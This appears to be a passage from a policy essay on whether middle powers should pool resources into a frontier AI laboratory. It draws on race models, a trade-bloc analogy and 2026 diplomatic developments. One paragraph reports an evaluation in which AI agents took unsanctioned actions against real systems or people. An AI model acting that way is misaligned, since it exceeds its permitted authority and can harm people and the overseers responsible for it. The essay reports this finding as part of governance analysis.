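In a more recent model, competition also speeds up development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies laboratories that gain from arriving first but bear only part of the danger their speed creates. Three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research, they would take 69 months. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and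 adjusted the model to fit it, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. In the main version of the model, each laboratory races harder as the number of laboratories grows.

Gan also finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because its rivals slow down only partly. An agreement between the United States and China would have the same weakness if it left out a capable third laboratory. The leaders would hesitate to slow down while a competitor a few months behind carried on, so the pool would have something close to a veto.

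### How well a middle-power pool fits the models

A pooled frontier laboratory would meet some of these assumptions. It would be another developer that could trade safety for speed, and its governments would probably be in a hurry after spending so much public money. A disaster caused by haste would hurt people far beyond the member states, so the members would bear only part of the harm.

Armstrong and colleagues make other assumptions that don't hold for the pool. They give every team the same chance of being highly skilled, but the pool would start behind and rely on American chips. They also assume equal enmity between all teams, but Canada or Germany would mind an American success much less than China would. And a government that mainly wants protection against being cut off needs a good model but doesn't need to be the first to build one.

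The effect also depends on what the members would do without the pool. Armstrong and colleagues consider encouraging groups to merge the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. If five middle powers were each going to race the two leaders, pooling would reduce the number of teams from seven to three, and the risk at full enmity from 86% to 67%. But few middle powers would build a frontier model alone, so a pool that tried to reach the frontier would more likely raise the number of teams from two to three.

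How far the pool is behind the leader also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a new technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If the competitors are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close to the leader, the laggard is willing to use the risky technology while it is still behind, and the shared risk falls once it catches up.

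Relations between middle powers and the United States fit the first case better, even after the June cut-off. A pool well behind the frontier would therefore add little danger, though one that reached the frontier might add more. China is closer to the second case. If it saw the pool as an extension of the American effort, it might feel further behind and take greater risks to catch up, even if the pool were careful.

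Behavioural evidence also gives some reason to worry about projects that are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. A simplified game is weak evidence of how governments would behave, since they have regulators, parliaments and time to think. But the finding is a good reason to write a pool's safety rules before its laboratory falls behind schedule.

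### Ten parties or three

The best argument that a pool would help is that it reduces the number of negotiating parties. If eight middle powers negotiated separately alongside the United States and China, the ten parties would form 45 pairs, and a dispute between any pair could hold up the talks. If the eight formed a pool that could negotiate for all of them, there would be only three parties and three pairs. The pool could then join an agreement as a body, much as the EU and its members negotiated together over Galileo's signals.

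The eight members would still have to agree among themselves, and eight parties form 28 pairs. Adding the three outside pairs gives 31, which is fewer than 45 but far more than three. How much the pool simplifies negotiation depends on how it makes decisions. If each member kept a veto, the leaders might have to satisfy all eight governments anyway.

The count also assumes that all ten parties had to sign. Rules on reporting accidents or preventing chip smuggling need many countries, because each has to apply them at home. A limit on frontier training mainly needs the countries where that training happens. Today the two leaders form a single pair, and a third country or bloc with its own frontier model would make three pairs. Pooling therefore simplifies negotiations on rules that everyone must apply, but complicates negotiations on a frontier limit if the pool reaches the frontier. A strong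 pool might also gain less from signing, as in the example based on Nash's rule, where a better fallback left less for an agreement to add.

A pool could contribute to an agreement without competing. American and Chinese companies are unlikely to open their models to each other's inspectors, so a third party could test the models, keep the results confidential and host the talks. Schwab and colleagues think that middle powers acting alone cannot write binding treaties to constrain frontier laboratories but can build the operational systems to support such treaties.

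The rules and bodies that govern general-purpose AI have little legal force so far. Schwab and colleagues examined rules in twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and that almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on the results. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

These bodies can still find important problems. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, over ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The institute did this work although Britain has no frontier developer, but it needed access to the models. Washington briefly tried to delay that access in the autumn. An international inspectorate would need a guaranteed right of access from both leaders.

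Inspection could also increase the risk by revealing laboratories' capabilities. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, partly because a leader that learns a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. Inspectors would therefore do better to report whether a laboratory has kept to the agreed limits without revealing how capable its systems are.

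### What happened with trade blocs

Economists have studied a similar question about trade. In the 1980s, regional trade agreements advanced in Europe and North America while worldwide talks stalled. Jagdish Bhagwati, an economist at Columbia University, asked whether regional blocs were building blocks for wider free trade or stumbling blocks to it. He feared they would draw political effort away from the worldwide trading system.

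In *The Move Toward Free Trade Zones*, Krugman (1991) models a world of many small provinces, each selling a different product, that form trade blocs of equal size. Provinces trade freely within their bloc, and each bloc sets the tariff on outside goods that most benefits its own members, taking other blocs' tariffs as given. Merging blocs removes tariffs from more trade, but it also diverts trade from outsiders and gives each bloc more market power, which it uses to charge higher tariffs.

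Welfare is highest with a single worldwide bloc and lowest with three, and Krugman gets this result for all three values he tries for how readily buyers switch between products. *Is Bilateralism Bad?*, his earlier paper on the model, reports the same minimum for all plausible values. Solving his equations for the middle value gives these results:

| Number of blocs | Tariff between blocs | World welfare (free trade = 100) |
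|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 100 |
| 2 | 42% | 95.0 |
| 3 | 40% | 94.6 |
| 4 | 39% | 94.9 |
| 10 | 36% | 97.1 |

In Krugman's model of trade blocs, welfare is lowest with three blocs, but going from two to three lowers it by less than half a point, while going from either to a single bloc raises it by about five points. By analogy, the damage from having three AI blocs instead of two may be small, so the main question about an AI pool is whether it changes the chance of a worldwide agreement. The model can't be used to answer this, because it assumes that each bloc sets its tariffs alone.

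Krugman treats the result with caution because the model ignores geography. Neighbours trade heavily with each other anyway, so regional blocs divert less trade than the model implies. Nitsch (1996), in *Do Three Trade Blocs Minimize World Welfare?*, finds that welfare is no longer lowest with three blocs once the model includes transport costs.

Two of Krugman's other observations are more useful for AI. First, he thinks countries outside the blocs would suffer most. In his example, the blocs raise their tariffs by 20 percentage points, and an outsider that sells them 15% of its national output loses almost 3% of its income. Countries too poor to join an AI pool could similarly end up choosing among three suppliers with no say in their rules. Second, he describes regional deals as "more a symptom than a cause" of the failure of worldwide trade talks. Middle powers may likewise be turning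 to pools because the leaders have offered them neither secure access nor a global agreement.

Later studies disagree about Bhagwati's question. *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* uses detailed American tariff data and finds that preferential agreements held back wider tariff cuts. *Are Trade Blocs Building or Stumbling Blocks?*, by Baldwin and Seghezza, examines 23 large trading nations and finds that they give their partners little or no preference on products with high general tariffs, the opposite of what the stumbling-block argument predicts.

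Kuenzel and Sharma (2021), in *Preferential Trade Agreements and MFN Tariffs*, cover more countries, from 2000 to 2011. When the share of a product's imports from trade-agreement partners rose by 10 percentage points, a country's tariff on outsiders fell by about 0.4 points. Their explanation is that governments lose tariff revenue when importers switch from an outsider to a partner, and a lower tariff on outsiders limits that loss.

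However, Kuenzel and Sharma find no significant effect for members of customs unions, which set a common tariff on outside goods. A pool that negotiates as one body is more like a customs union than a looser trade agreement. Its single position would simplify talks, but members could not open up to outsiders on their own. But AI blocs should have a stronger reason to agree than trade blocs have, because an AI disaster could hurt every bloc, while a tariff mostly hurts a country's trading partners and its own consumers.

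### Three roles for a pool

A pool could become a third competitor, join a leader's project as a group, or act as a broker between the leaders. The charter its founders wrote would influence which of these it became.

| Role | Charter terms that would push the pool towards it |
|---|---|
| Third competitor | A duty to match the frontier, private shareholders, exclusive licences, and no procedure for pausing |
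| Joint entrant to a leader's project | Power to transfer staff and chips, one binding vote on entry, and a ban on separate deals |
| Broker | A ceiling on its own training runs, funding from subscriptions, inspection of its own laboratory, and strict confidentiality |

Leicht's $500 billion laboratory would be a competitor, and his plan to sell shares to private investors would make it harder to stop. Those investors would be paying for a chance to lead the market, and a worldwide limit would reduce the value of their shares. The laboratory could reduce this problem by adopting a charter that required it to accept any limit both leaders accepted, and by telling investors about that requirement before they bought shares.

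If middle powers joined a leader's project together, the number of frontier competitors would stay at two. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a similar bargain, in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement if both sides keep gaining from it. But when being first brings large rewards, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A pool of middle powers that was far behind would presumably have little to give up, and one that had nearly caught up might prefer to race.

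China's reaction to joint entry is hard to predict. Belfield expects an allied project to reassure rivals, but China's leaders might conclude that their main competitor had gained the researchers and money of half a dozen countries.

A broker would need both leaders to trust it, and many candidate members have already taken sides. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, so China would have little reason to accept them as neutral inspectors. Switzerland is not among the named signatories and might be more acceptable as a host, but it would need technical staff from other countries.

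A broker might also share safety research with both leaders, though *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns of risk compensation, in which states use a dangerous technology because it has become a little safer. Research that supported an agreed limit would avoid some of this problem, since the limit would stop the leaders from responding to better safety by moving faster.

Europe's EFAI laboratory has not settled into any of these roles. As a non-profit that plans to practise open science, it is under less pressure to compete than a company would be. In Gan's model, laboratories slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their findings at once, because none can get ahead. EFAI could not produce this effect alone, because the American companies could still keep their findings secret. If EFAI gave member companies exclusive licences, it would move closer to the competitor's role.

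### Coordination in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Any limit on frontier development needs at least the consent of both countries, and they could agree on one without a middle-power pool as long as no pool had a comparable model. They would still need a way to check each other's compliance, and a broker could help with that.

The same month, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. In the model, it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by speeding up as before.

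Canada's government has suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate AI models internationally, BetaKit reported in October. It would follow the example of the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate financial rules. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the new board could come about through the G7 or the G20, among other routes. A G7 board could start sooner, but it would leave out China, which belongs to the G20 and is one of the two countries whose models most need regulating.

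Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission told BetaKit that the risks of AI are global but that no international rules match the EU's AI Act. A board could begin by comparing national rules and test results. Its members could do this without owning a frontier model, just as members of the Financial Stability Board can regulate the banks in their own markets without having to run the world's largest banks. An AI board would need similar authority over the companies that sell models in its members' countries.

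BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026, a few days after the American order against Anthropic. Speakers wanted middle powers to create an authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One policy advocate said that employees of several American laboratories also wanted middle powers to act, because they did not trust their own government on safety.

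Another speaker, an adviser, said more bluntly that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the right chips to make such a statement. The adviser seems to have meant bargaining chips, and saw a coalition as the way to get them.

*Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) proposes an alliance that would share computers and research and also press for worldwide limits. Tapscott supports slowing the race to AI that can improve itself beyond human control. He accepts that middle powers cannot force American or Chinese laboratories to stop, but thinks they can use their combined economic and diplomatic weight to seek broader agreements. They could also license and inspect the most powerful systems, and require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and serious failures.

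Middle powers could enforce licences at home without a frontier model of their own, by refusing market access to companies that did not comply. They would first need a fallback, such as shared computers for running open-weight models, so that hospitals and companies could manage without a banned product. But the open models would have to meet the same safety rules, and withdrawing a model that people have already downloaded is far harder than shutting down an online service.

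A frontier model would give the bloc one more bargaining asset, since members could offer to stop developing it if the leaders also slowed down. But members would first have to spend years and perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars building it, which would speed up the race. By the time the model was good enough to bargain with, its staff, investors and military users would all have reasons to keep it.
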